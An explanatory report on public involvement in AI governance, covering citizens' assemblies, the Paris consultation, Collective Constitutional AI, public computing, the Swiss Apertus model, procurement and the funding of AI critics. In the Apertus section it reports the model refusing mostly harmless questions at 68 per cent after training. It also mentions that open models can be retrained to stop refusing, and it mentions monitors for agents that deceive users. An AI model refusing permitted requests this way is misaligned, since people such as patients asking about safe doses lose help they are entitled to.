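The panel wanted a global body on AI in which citizens would sit alongside governments, companies and unions. It also wanted a British system of governance with citizens at its centre, and training to help people through changes at work. Reviewing the week, the panel was glad to have heard about jobs, education, elections and the creative industries, according to Connected by Data's *People's Panel on AI Bulletin 5* (2023).

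The British government had not commissioned the panel and was not obliged to respond to it, and there is no sign that it published a response. Before the summit, a parliamentarian had asked the AI minister how the government would involve the public. The minister pointed to its existing consultations on AI strategy and regulation, which had each received a little over 400 responses, according to City AM's *Why the next part of the Government’s AI safety plan should be citizen engagement*. The academic research project Public Voices in AI later worked with the panel as an example of how to include the public, according to UKAIRS.

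### The consultation before Paris

France consulted far more people, through an online exercise. Five organisations ran it with the French presidency: the civic technology company Make.org, the think tank The Future Society, France's digital council, and institutes at Sciences Po and the École normale supérieure. From 16 September to 4 November 2024, anyone could propose an idea or vote on other people's. In *What are your ideas for shaping AI to serve the public good?* (2024), the organisers reported 11,661 participants, 575 proposals and 121,325 votes, or about ten votes per participant.

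This was an open consultation, whose participants were neither randomly selected nor given balanced evidence. Make.org grouped similar proposals and sorted them by votes. Fifteen ideas were popular, including human control over AI, stronger laws and a global ethics framework. Nine others divided participants, including adding AI to school curricula and letting it guide public policy.

The Future Society separately consulted more than 200 experts from universities, charities, unions and scientific bodies, according to its *Citizens and Experts Unite*. The organisers merged the two exercises into five priorities. *Consultations ahead of the AI Summit* lists these priorities and the results proposed for the summit. Readers can compare them with the closing statement published by the Prime Minister of Canada.

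| Priority | What the consultations proposed | Closest match in the statement |
|---|---|---|
| Global governance | A scientific panel on AI risks, and a way in for civil society and poorer countries | Support for the UN's panel and Dialogue |
| Safety standards | A report card on companies' promises, and clear thresholds | A clause noting the voluntary commitments |
| Education and work | A global education initiative, and a task force on disruption to jobs | A network of observatories on AI and jobs |
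| Environment | A public ranking of models, and mandatory efficiency standards | An observatory on AI's energy use |
| Public-interest AI | A shared "AI Commons", and a global charter | A platform and incubator |

Four of the five seem to have done fairly well, but the closest matches are weak evidence that the consultation had any influence. On 22 September 2024, six days after the consultation opened, world leaders agreed to create the UN panel and Dialogue. Public-interest AI was the hosts' own theme and was already in the consultation's question. A smaller group of countries also issued a Paris charter on AI in the public interest, which resembles the proposed global charter, though the hosts may have planned it anyway. The proposals that would have let outsiders check or compel companies, such as the report card and the mandatory standards, are missing from the outcomes.

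The statement does not mention the consultation. Anne Bouverot, the French president's envoy for the summit, thanked the participants and said she was "glad that they are calling us to action", which is polite but does not show which ideas the government took up. *The AI Action Summit and beyond*, written a month before the summit, asked future hosts to explain how civil society's contributions had shaped the agenda. Jeni Tennison, who runs Connected by Data, later wrote in the Deccan Herald that the French had made a "genuine attempt" to gather views from around the world, but that the wish to promote national companies and attract investment had driven the agenda.

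### Newer exercises

The Swiss assembly's 40 members agreed on 20 proposals, including a federal AI office, support for people changing careers and labels for work made by humans. They also agreed that everyone should stay free not to use AI. The assembly gave its members four days to learn about the issues, which the questionnaire could not do. Of the questionnaire's 734 respondents, 27 per cent did not know who should bear the main responsibility for governing AI. No authority had promised to respond to the proposals, so the members could do little more than present them "in the hope that they will be well received".

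According to the Conseil de l'IA et du numérique's *IA la voie citoyenne*, citizens drawn by lot joined the AI commission of France's Economic, Social and Environmental Council, a constitutional advisory body whose opinions do not bind the government. Make.org ran another open consultation in 2025, this time with the AI ministry as a partner. *Comment l’IA peut-elle améliorer la vie des Français en limitant les risques ?* (2025) records 33,922 participants but only 102,236 votes, or about three each, so most people took part only briefly.

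British organisers have mostly held shorter meetings. The Royal Academy of Engineering's *People's AI Stewardship Summit* (2025) describes the last of five events, a meeting in London where members of the public talked with entrepreneurs, policymakers and academics. In 2026 a report from Edinburgh called for a permanent, properly funded citizens' assembly on AI. The University of Edinburgh's *Citizens' assembly key to giving public a voice on AI* says the proposal is consistent with a 2025 survey in which 60 per cent of British adults felt they had no meaningful input into government decisions on AI.

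At the global level there are more plans than results. About 70 students, mostly from elite Paris institutions, drafted a roadmap during the Paris summit week, according to the Fondation de l'ENS, but they were not representative of the world's population. Connected by Data's *A Citizens' Track on AI Governance* sets out a campaign to connect local assemblies with international meetings, and in July 2026 the campaigners sent recommendations for the next UN Dialogue. The Social Science Research Council's *A Citizens Track on AI Governance* summarises their argument that AI policy made without the people it affects will lack legitimacy and risk a backlash.

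Landemore and Tang (2026), in *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, have a more ambitious plan, a global assembly drawn from all humanity. They compare the AI race to a stag hunt, a problem from game theory. The hunters can catch a stag only if they all hold their positions, but any one of them can leave to catch a hare. Each would rather share the stag, and goes after the hare only if he doubts the others. Landemore and Tang argue that companies and governments would likewise prefer a shared slowdown but don't trust their rivals to keep to it. The companies and governments need somebody to verify what each laboratory is doing, and a witness whom all sides find credible. Evaluators chosen by the companies, who judge models against the companies' own thresholds, cannot reassure Beijing or Washington, but an assembly independent of both governments might.

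This depends on the race being a stag hunt. If a government would rather lead alone than slow down together, it will keep racing even when it knows its rival has stopped, and no witness can change that. Members from authoritarian countries might also be unable to speak freely. But even an assembly that both governments ignored might make it harder for either to claim its people want the race.

### Public input into a model's rules

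Companies can use public views without waiting for governments. By 2023 Anthropic was already training its models with a "constitution", a list of principles that a model uses to criticise and grade its own answers. That year it worked with the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, on Collective Constitutional AI, an experiment to see what would happen if the public wrote the list.

The researchers recruited about 1,000 American adults, roughly matched to the population by age, sex, income and region, and left out people who knew nothing about generative AI. Participants voted on proposed rules and added their own, on a platform that groups people who vote alike. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast over 38,000 votes. The researchers removed duplicates and unusable statements, kept those with broad support across the groups, and reworded them as principles. About half of the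 ideas in these principles overlapped with Anthropic's constitution. Participants put more weight than Anthropic on impartiality and on making AI accessible to disabled people.

The researchers then trained two small models, one on each constitution. The models performed about equally well on language and mathematics tests and had similar political leanings. People who talked to them found them equally helpful and harmless. The model trained on the public constitution showed less bias, especially about disability and physical appearance, on a test covering nine kinds of social stereotype.

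The public's rules changed the model a little and did no visible damage to it. But the participants never met or heard evidence, so the exercise was closer to a poll that took suggestions than to an assembly. Anthropic also decided who could take part, which statements to discard and how to turn the rest into training data. In 2024 it added one principle from the experiment, on respect for disability rights, to the constitution of its commercial Claude 3 models. The much longer constitution it published in January 2026 was mainly the work of its own staff.

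Other companies have continued to consult the public. Meta and a Stanford laboratory held a forum in 2023 in which more than 1,500 people in four countries discussed chatbots, and Meta, Oracle and Cohere were among the backers of a similar forum on AI agents in 2025. OpenAI paid ten teams $100,000 each in 2023 to test democratic ways of setting rules for AI. In August 2025 it compared the views of about 1,000 people around the world with the rules it had written for its models. Where the two differed, it changed some rules and explained publicly why it had kept others. OpenAI gave a fuller explanation than the French government gave its 11,661 participants, though it was free to reject any of the views it had collected.

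### Approval without power

Critics of these exercises say that they let a government or company claim public approval while keeping control of every decision. Tennison gives a crude example from New Delhi, where she saw students brought in to raise attendance and women added to panels at the last minute. Even a well-run assembly can be used this way, since a minister can publicise the citizens' involvement and quote the recommendation he already agreed with.

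The funders of a consultation also tend to choose its question. The Paris consultation, supported by the insurer AXA, the consultancy Capgemini Invent and the policy group Fathom, was a call for ideas on making AI serve the public good. The 2025 French consultation, whose sponsors included the organisers of a technology trade fair, was about how AI could improve people's lives while limiting the risks. Neither included the question of whether people wanted more AI. Participants in the Paris consultation still made fourteen proposals to stop using AI altogether, which the organisers reported as an idea that divided people. A university's AI research centre hosted the Swiss assembly, and one of the assembly's requests was for long-term research funding. The members may well have reached that view unprompted, but it would have been more convincing if the organiser had had no stake in the answer.

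Supporters reply that, before the assembly meets, the sponsor should commit to answering every recommendation publicly by a fixed date and giving reasons for each refusal. Members would still have no power to decide, but a minister could no longer accept the convenient proposals and ignore the rest, and journalists could check whether the sponsor had kept its commitment. This would put the exercise at the third of the four stages of influence.

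The evidence for this is encouraging but thin, and it comes mostly from outside AI. When Ireland set up its Constitutional Convention in 2012, the government promised to answer each recommendation within four months. It answered some late and rejected or shelved many, but it held a referendum on same-sex marriage, which passed in 2015. A later assembly recommended wider access to abortion, a parliamentary committee examined its proposals, and voters removed the constitutional ban in 2018. The duty to respond may have mattered less than the politics, because Irish leaders had reasons to want somebody else to act first on both subjects.

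France promised more but had fewer formal procedures for following through. In 2019 President Macron told the 150 members of a climate convention that he would pass on their proposals "without filter". He immediately rejected three of the 149 proposals, and his government diluted many others. In 2021 the members rated the government's use of their work at an average of 3.3 out of 10. The promise did not secure the policies, but it was specific enough that people could easily see he had broken it.

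In a small success for public participation in AI, the French digital council adopted the priorities that people gave it in an online consultation. It could do so easily because they concerned only its own programme and cost companies nothing.

Ireland may provide a harder test. A parliamentary committee on AI recommended a citizens' assembly in its first interim report, as one of 85 recommendations, according to Irish Legal News' *Call for citizens’ assembly on AI policy and ethics*. The committee repeated the request in June 2026, and its vice-chair, James Geoghegan, urged the government to act (Fine Gael, *Government should establish Citizens’ Assembly on Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). He belongs to a governing party, so he has some chance of success. If parliament sets up the assembly on the usual Irish terms, ministers will have to respond there to each recommendation, including any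 that would be expensive for the technology companies with European headquarters in Dublin.

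## Money, computing power and publicly built AI

An assembly needs money for letters, hotel rooms and facilitators. Tests, scorecards and lawsuits cost money too, and most of that money pays for people's work. Suppose the patients' charity sends a chatbot 10,000 questions about doses. If each answer costs one cent, the charity pays $100. A pharmacist who spends two minutes checking each answer needs 333 hours, about two months of full-time work. But when researchers train a large model themselves, computing becomes one of the biggest costs.

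### The gap between universities and companies

Researchers measure computing in GPU hours. One GPU hour is an hour of work by one GPU, the kind of chip that trains and runs AI models. Swisscom (2025), which helped fund Switzerland's public language model, Apertus, reports that the national supercomputing centre, CSCS, devoted more than 10 million GPU hours to the model and related research. A professor with four chips would need 285 years to do that much computing. Alps, the Swiss public supercomputer, could do it in about 39 days if it did nothing else. In 2025 xAI had enough chips at one site in Memphis to do it in roughly 50 hours.

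| Machine | Who runs it | Advanced AI chips in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Colossus, Memphis | xAI | About 200,000 |
| JUPITER, Jülich | A German research centre, with EU funding | About 24,000 |
| Alps, Lugano | CSCS | About 10,800 |
| Isambard-AI, Bristol | University of Bristol, with British government funding | About 5,400 |

Most of these chips belong to the same generation, so the numbers are reasonably comparable. But the table overstates how much computing power universities have, because many projects share each public machine. Alps also runs Switzerland's weather forecasts. Companies have built larger sites since 2025.

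The shortage prevents academics from training a frontier model, and from repeating a company's training run to see whether a different choice would have made the model safer. They also struggle to test whether a safety method that works on a small model still works on one a hundred times larger. Even running a large model can be too much for a university group. At one byte per parameter, a model with a trillion parameters, or weights, takes up a terabyte of memory, which requires thirteen chips with 80 gigabytes each.

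Much useful research needs little computing power. Researchers can collect examples of bad medical advice from AI systems, write better tests or interview people an AI system has rejected, all without a supercomputer. Small-scale training also takes less computing power than many academics assume. In 2024 Apoorv Khandelwal and colleagues at Brown University showed that four chips could train a one-billion-parameter model in 18 days. Its original developers had used 64 chips for three days, more than twice as much computing.

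Academics can also study models that others have paid to train. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates that models with published weights trail closed ones by about four months. As long as companies keep publishing weights, academics therefore trail them much less in the models they can study than in the models they can build.

Universities in poorer countries are further behind. *The Global Majority in International AI Governance* (Okolo and Raji, 2026) describes a cycle in which many of these universities lack advanced computers and specialised teachers, while large companies abroad attract their best researchers with higher pay. Poor connections and a shortage of computing power also make it harder to collect and process local data, so models represent local languages badly. Free computing time would help with only part of this, because universities also need people who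 know how to use it.

### How governments share out computing time

The US National Science Foundation opened a pilot of the National AI Research Resource in January 2024. Researchers and teachers at American universities and non-profits apply with a short proposal. If reviewers approve it, the applicant gets time on a government supercomputer or credits donated by a technology company. The donations let the pilot start without waiting for Congress to pay for new machines, but the companies decide what to donate and for how long.

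Britain has spent more of its money on computers. Its AI Research Resource includes Isambard-AI and a smaller computer in Cambridge, and the government plans to expand its capacity twentyfold by 2030. Researchers compete for access, and awards vary in size. The government also promised priority on the new computers to its AI Safety Institute, which tests AI systems.

The EU and its member states jointly own supercomputers and divide the computing time roughly in proportion to what each paid. Scientists compete for the EU's share on the quality of their proposals. Start-ups and small companies can get free computing time and technical help through centres called AI Factories. The EU has more public capacity than Britain, but that capacity is partly meant to support industry, so researchers who want to examine AI companies have to share it with start-up founders.

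California's cluster, CalCompute, is still a plan. SB 53, the state's AI safety law, calls for a group of academics, officials, and labour and public-interest representatives to design it and report to the legislature by 1 January 2027. The law made even this design work depend on money from a later budget.

Reviewers in these schemes tend to favour applicants who already know how to write a scientific proposal, so the patients' charity would probably need a university partner to get any computing time. Governments also have to choose between hundreds of small projects and a few very large ones, and Switzerland gave a large share of its computing time to one very large project.

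### Apertus

ETH Zurich, EPFL and CSCS released the first Apertus models in September 2025. The first technical report, *Apertus* (Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues, 2025), lists contributors from ten institutions, including a law firm. Lawyers were useful because the team had decided to train only on data it could openly account for.

The team trained two models on Alps, one with 8 billion parameters and one with 70 billion. Apertus 1.5 followed on 24 July 2026. For this version, the team continued training both models and added support for images and sound, as well as an optional mode in which the model reasons before answering (Xu, Turki and colleagues, *Apertus 1.5*, 2026).

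Many companies call a model open when they have published only its weights. Mozilla checked sixteen notable open releases and found that none came with the full description of training data that the standard definition of open-source AI requires. The Apertus team publishes its models' weights, training data, code and training methods, along with a charter of the values it wants the models to follow. It leaves out of its training data any website whose owner has told web crawlers to stay away, including pages copied before the owner objected.

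This openness still has gaps, since a public document can be hard to understand. *Apertus v1.5* (2026), from the AI Accountability Lab at Trinity College Dublin, gives the public summary of the training data only 48 out of 100 for the clarity of its general information.

Full openness lets researchers investigate questions that they could not answer from the published weights alone. The team also releases copies of the model saved during training, so outsiders can find when an unsafe behaviour first appeared and examine the data the model was learning from at the time. Researchers have already used the small model's internal activity to detect that it was about to start repeating itself.

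#### How good it is

Xu and colleagues report the larger model's scores alongside those of its rivals. OLMo, from an American non-profit, is also fully open, while Alibaba's Qwen and Google's Gemma have published weights. The scores below are percentages, measured with reasoning mode switched off.

| Test | Apertus 1.5 (70 billion) | OLMo 3.1 (32 billion) | Qwen3.5 (27 billion) | Gemma 4 (31 billion) |
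|---|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 76.5 | 80.1 | 89.5 | 90.5 |
| Following instructions (IFEval) | 87.8 | 86.7 | 88.0 | 90.9 |
| Mathematics (MATH-500) | 64.0 | 79.6 | 89.6 | 96.4 |
| Programming (HumanEval) | 70.3 | 86.9 | 96.2 | 92.0 |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA) | 32.1 | 35.3 | 61.8 | 72.1 |
| Questions about Switzerland | 69.8 | 61.4 | 74.3 | 77.8 |

Apertus follows instructions about as well as the others, but it is far behind in mathematics and programming. The science test has four possible answers to each question, so a score of 32 is not much better than guessing. Gemma and Qwen even do better on questions about Switzerland. Apertus is even further behind the best models a customer can buy, which include none of these rivals.

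Supporters often attribute the gap to the team's refusal to use some data. Leslie Teo of AI Singapore, a government-backed programme, told Swissinfo in *Has Swiss AI model Apertus lived up to the hype?* that truly open developers have to give up some data and that performance suffers. This is probably part of the explanation, but OLMo, which is also fully open and has fewer than half as many parameters, does much better at mathematics. The Swiss team's other choices must matter as well, including its decision to spread training over many languages, with about 40 per cent of the data in languages other than English.

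That decision helps where commercial models are weak. In a speech recognition test, both Apertus models made far fewer errors in Polish and Ukrainian than the three specialised audio models tested alongside them, though they did worse in English.

The safety results are mixed. Anyone who downloads an open model can train it to stop refusing dangerous requests, so the team tested versions with the refusals removed. Xu and colleagues write that the main defence against misuse is the models' limited ability, so this defence will weaken as Apertus improves. The released models, however, are very cautious. On a test of mostly harmless questions that resemble harmful ones, the larger model's refusal rate rose from 3 to 68 per cent during the later stages of training. A hospital would have to test carefully for such refusals, because a question about the highest safe dose of a medicine is easy to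 mistake for a harmful one.

#### Who uses it

Apertus passed four million downloads in its first year, but downloads are a poor measure of use because one person can download a model many times or never open it. Oleg Lavrovsky, who leads the Apertus community, knew of at least 70 deployments outside the project and more than a hundred derivative versions. AI Singapore adapted Apertus for South-East Asian languages partly because it could find out exactly what data the model was trained on.

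The canton of Ticino has the most convincing use of Apertus. Its migration office handles personal documents in several languages, and the canton now translates them with Apertus on its own systems, so officials don't have to send asylum seekers' papers to a commercial provider. The task needs good translation and confidentiality, so the model's weakness at programming does not matter. According to CSCS (2026), the Basel news site Bajour runs Apertus in its own newsroom and has built a tool that searches years of cantonal parliament transcripts for politicians who have contradicted themselves.

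Other users are not convinced. The Zurich agency Liip compared Apertus 1.5 with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna on twenty questions for a service that tells residents about the city. Luna won six, Apertus won two and they tied on twelve. The first version of Apertus had done slightly worse against an older OpenAI model, losing nine and winning three. A year after Apertus launched, Liip had still not used it for a client because it too often added claims that the city's documents did not support.

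A public model also needs somebody to run it for people who don't own the right computers. CSCS has started a service for Swiss academics, and Public AI offers the model to everyone else through a chat page and a developer platform (*With 1.5x the love, from Switzerland*, 2026).

Imanol Schlag, one of the project's leaders, says that Apertus is not meant to compete with the best private models. That is a fair response to people who expected it to match ChatGPT, but it doesn't fully address the concerns of Swiss researchers who want time on Alps for other work. Lavrovsky acknowledges that there is a debate about the project's share of that time. If Apertus 2.0, due in 2027, still has only a few dozen serious users, the critics will have a stronger case.

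### Current AI

Current AI, a non-profit that aims to create a "public option" for AI, is the main funding initiative to come out of the Paris summit's theme of public-interest AI. The MacArthur Foundation, one of its funders, announced in February 2025 that the partnership was starting with $400 million and hoped to raise $2.5 billion over five years. The money would fund work such as improving access to local data on health and education.

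Seventeen months later, Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Current AI is building a public alternative to Big Tech AI* that commitments had passed $400 million and that the organisation had only just started spending. The French government had provided €100 million. Other backers included the Ford Foundation, Salesforce and Google DeepMind.

The total committed to Current AI hardly grew in a year and a half, and committed money has not necessarily been received. Spending has only begun, so it is too early to judge results. The slow start is not necessarily a failure, since a new organisation that hands out $400 million in its first months will probably waste some of it. But its chief executive, Ayah Bdeir, describes an alternative as free and available as the World Wide Web, and Current AI's grants have not yet produced one that people can use.

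Fortune reported in October 2026 that Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta planned to spend a combined total of roughly $740 billion on buildings and equipment that year. At that rate, they would spend $400 million in less than five hours.

The comparison is rough. Amazon's share includes parcel warehouses, and much of the companies' equipment will serve paying customers for years instead of training new models. The $740 billion also excludes salaries, while Current AI's fund has to cover all its expenses for several years. Current AI can be useful without matching the companies' spending. If a GPU hour costs $2, the computing behind Apertus would cost about $20 million, and $400 million would pay for twenty such projects, though finding twenty teams able to do the work might be harder than paying for them.

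### Whether public AI only enriches the same companies

Alps, Isambard-AI and JUPITER all use chips from Nvidia, the American company that dominates the market. A government that builds a public supercomputer to reduce its dependence on American technology therefore starts by spending a large sum on American chips.

Deshmukh and colleagues think governments like to offer people access to AI because this avoids the question of who controls it. They wonder whether start-ups that build on other firms' models will be more than "barnacles on the hull of Big Tech companies". Their best example is India's public payment system. The state created an open protocol that any company could use, but Google Pay and Walmart-owned PhonePe now dominate it and control what people see.

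American science depends on companies more directly. Trump's Genesis Mission, which the Department of Energy runs, aims to speed up research with AI. Nvidia, AMD, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are giving it $2.4 billion in AI credits, according to *Trump to unveil $2.4B in AI credits to boost federal research* (Constantin, 2026). That is six times what Current AI has raised, but credits can only be spent on the donor's products and usually cost the donor less than their face value. Scientists who build their work around one company's model will have good reason to pay for that model when the credits run out.

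The criticism applies much more to renting than to owning. A cloud company can raise its prices or end the contract, and the owner of a model can withdraw it. Nvidia can't take back chips that are already in Lugano, and nobody can withdraw Apertus from Ticino's computers. The canton also keeps control of its documents. Dependence returns when the chips wear out and have to be replaced. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration left Switzerland off a list of allies that could buy advanced chips without limits, though the Trump administration dropped the rule in May, before it took effect.

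Public projects also let people learn how large models work without joining a company that sells them. Regulators, testers and standards committees are short of people with this knowledge. The projects provide this benefit even if Apertus does not outperform other models at mathematics, though many of the people they train will later take better-paid jobs at AI companies.

Public AI is therefore a reasonable purchase for a government that needs confidentiality, support for a neglected language, or research that companies don't allow. It is a weak substitute for competition policy, because a few good public models do not stop four companies from owning most of the data centres. A government that wants to change that will have to use its powers over mergers and market abuse.

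### The government as a customer

Governments also buy a lot of commercial AI, and they can set conditions in their contracts that the law does not require. A public contract can require a supplier to report faults, hand over the buyer's data in a usable form when the contract ends, and let auditors test the system. In April 2025 the White House budget office told federal agencies to include terms that stop suppliers from training commercial models on non-public government data without permission.

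In 2020 Amsterdam published standard clauses for buying algorithms that affect residents. Suppliers have to disclose what data and assumptions they used, help the city explain individual decisions to the people concerned, and let it inspect the system. They can ask the city to keep trade secrets confidential, but they can't refuse an inspection to protect those secrets. Experts working with the European Commission later used the clauses as a starting point for model contracts for buying AI, which any public body in the EU can adopt.

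In the same way, the health ministry could put the charity's fifteen-day reporting rule into its next contract for hospital chatbots without waiting for parliament. It could then withhold payment if the supplier failed to report an error. This would protect the hospital's patients but not people using the same company's public chatbot at home, unless the company found it easier to apply the rule to everyone.

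Attaching conditions to public purchases has other limits. A large supplier may refuse a small town's conditions, so towns do better when they use the same clauses. Towns also need staff to carry out the inspections their contracts allow. And governments can use their purchases for any political purpose. In July 2025, President Trump ordered US agencies to buy only language models that are "ideologically neutral", which gives officials a way to punish a company for answers they dislike.

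### Who pays the critics

Foundations support many of the groups that criticise AI companies. The largest recent commitment is $500 million over five years from Humanity AI, a joint fund of ten American foundations (Griffin, 2026, *Humanity AI's First $18M*). In May 2026 it announced $8 million for a first group of organisations and $10 million for an open competition (Mellon Foundation, 2026, *Humanity AI Announces More Than $18 Million in New Grants*). The AI Now Institute, whose staff co-wrote the critique of public AI, was among the first recipients (Siegel Family Endowment, *Who Controls AI?*).

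European groups have much less money. The European AI & Society Fund's *€1.8 million to sustain 14 public interest organisations* describes two-year grants. They average about €64,000 a year per organisation, enough for perhaps one employee.

Most philanthropic money for AI does not pay for criticism. In 2025 the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation gave more than $75 million in 149 grants to recipients such as a farm advice service and a medical relief charity that use AI in their own work, according to Devex's *McGovern Foundation’s AI grants prioritize institutions over breakthroughs* (2025). The foundation also gave $500,000 to the ACLU Foundation, an American civil liberties group, partly to test for discrimination online.

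AI companies and bodies linked to them are large donors too. The OpenAI Foundation gave $40.5 million to 208 American community organisations in its first wave of grants and has promised another $50 million for 2026, according to its *Update on the People-First AI Fund*. The first wave was five times what Humanity AI gave its first recipients. Recipients can spend the OpenAI Foundation's grants as they like, but a charity that hopes for a second grant may hesitate to sign the next petition asking California's attorney general to investigate OpenAI.

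Academics who rely on government money to stay independent of companies can still lose their funding after an election. In April 2025 the US National Science Foundation cancelled hundreds of research grants, including many on misinformation, because they no longer fitted the agency's priorities.

### Whether money changes the findings

The best evidence that funding can influence research conclusions comes from medicine. A 2017 review by Cochrane, an organisation that assesses medical research, combined 75 papers comparing studies of drugs and devices. Studies with industry funding were 34 per cent more likely than other studies to reach conclusions that favoured the sponsor's product. The usual checks on study quality did not explain the difference. A company can get a favourable result without falsifying data, for instance by comparing its drug with a weak rival or by paying for the studies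 most likely to succeed.

AI research has not been studied as thoroughly. In 2021 Mohamed and Moustafa Abdalla found that more than half of the AI professors whose funding they could trace at four leading North American universities had received money from large technology companies. This shows how common the ties are, but not that the money changed anyone's conclusions. Companies may simply fund the best-known people in the field.

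Funders influence which questions researchers study. Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* describes more than $5 million for eleven projects on serious problems such as biological threats, cybersecurity and the behaviour of AI agents. In one project, the testing group Apollo Research is building monitors to catch agents that deceive their users. The European AI & Society Fund's *Four programmes to shape AI* describes €450,000 for eight fellows to investigate the market power of AI companies. The Frontier Model Forum, as the companies' own association, would probably not fund that work. Foundations have preferences too, and one that wants to shift power away from technology companies is unlikely to seek out researchers who think those companies should have more.

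A rare public dispute in 2017 shows how difficult it is to prove that a donor has put pressure on researchers. The American think tank New America parted with a team that had praised a large EU fine against Google, one of the think tank's donors. The team's leader, Barry Lynn, blamed Google. New America said he had been a bad colleague, and Google denied any part in the decision. Whichever account was true, the dispute could have made other researchers more cautious about what they wrote.

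Several safeguards would make such cases rarer. Funders can agree in writing not to see results early or block publication. Researchers can publish their question and method before collecting data, so they cannot quietly drop an unwelcome result. A group can also cap the share of its income that comes from any one donor, although a charity offered only one grant may not have that choice. Longer unrestricted grants help because the recipient doesn't have to please funders every year.

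Joint funds such as Humanity AI put some distance between each donor and the people it supports, but one committee's change of mind can then hurt many organisations at once. Griffin saw no sign of an open competition for the first Humanity AI grants, which is a poor precedent for a fund that wants to change who makes decisions about AI.

Disclosing company funding is the cheapest safeguard, and disclosures should include donated computing power. A researcher who needs $50,000 of a company's computing credits to finish her next experiment has as much reason to please the company as one who receives $50,000 in cash.
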